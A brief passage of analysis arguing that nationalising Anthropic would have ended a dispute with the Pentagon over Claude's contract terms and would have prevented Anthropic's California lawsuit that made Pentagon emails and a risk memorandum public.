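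Full nationalisation would have ended the dispute over Claude's terms, because the government would have been on both sides of the contract. It would also have prevented Anthropic's lawsuit in California, which made the Pentagon's emails and risk memorandum public, because a government-owned developer could not have sued the government.
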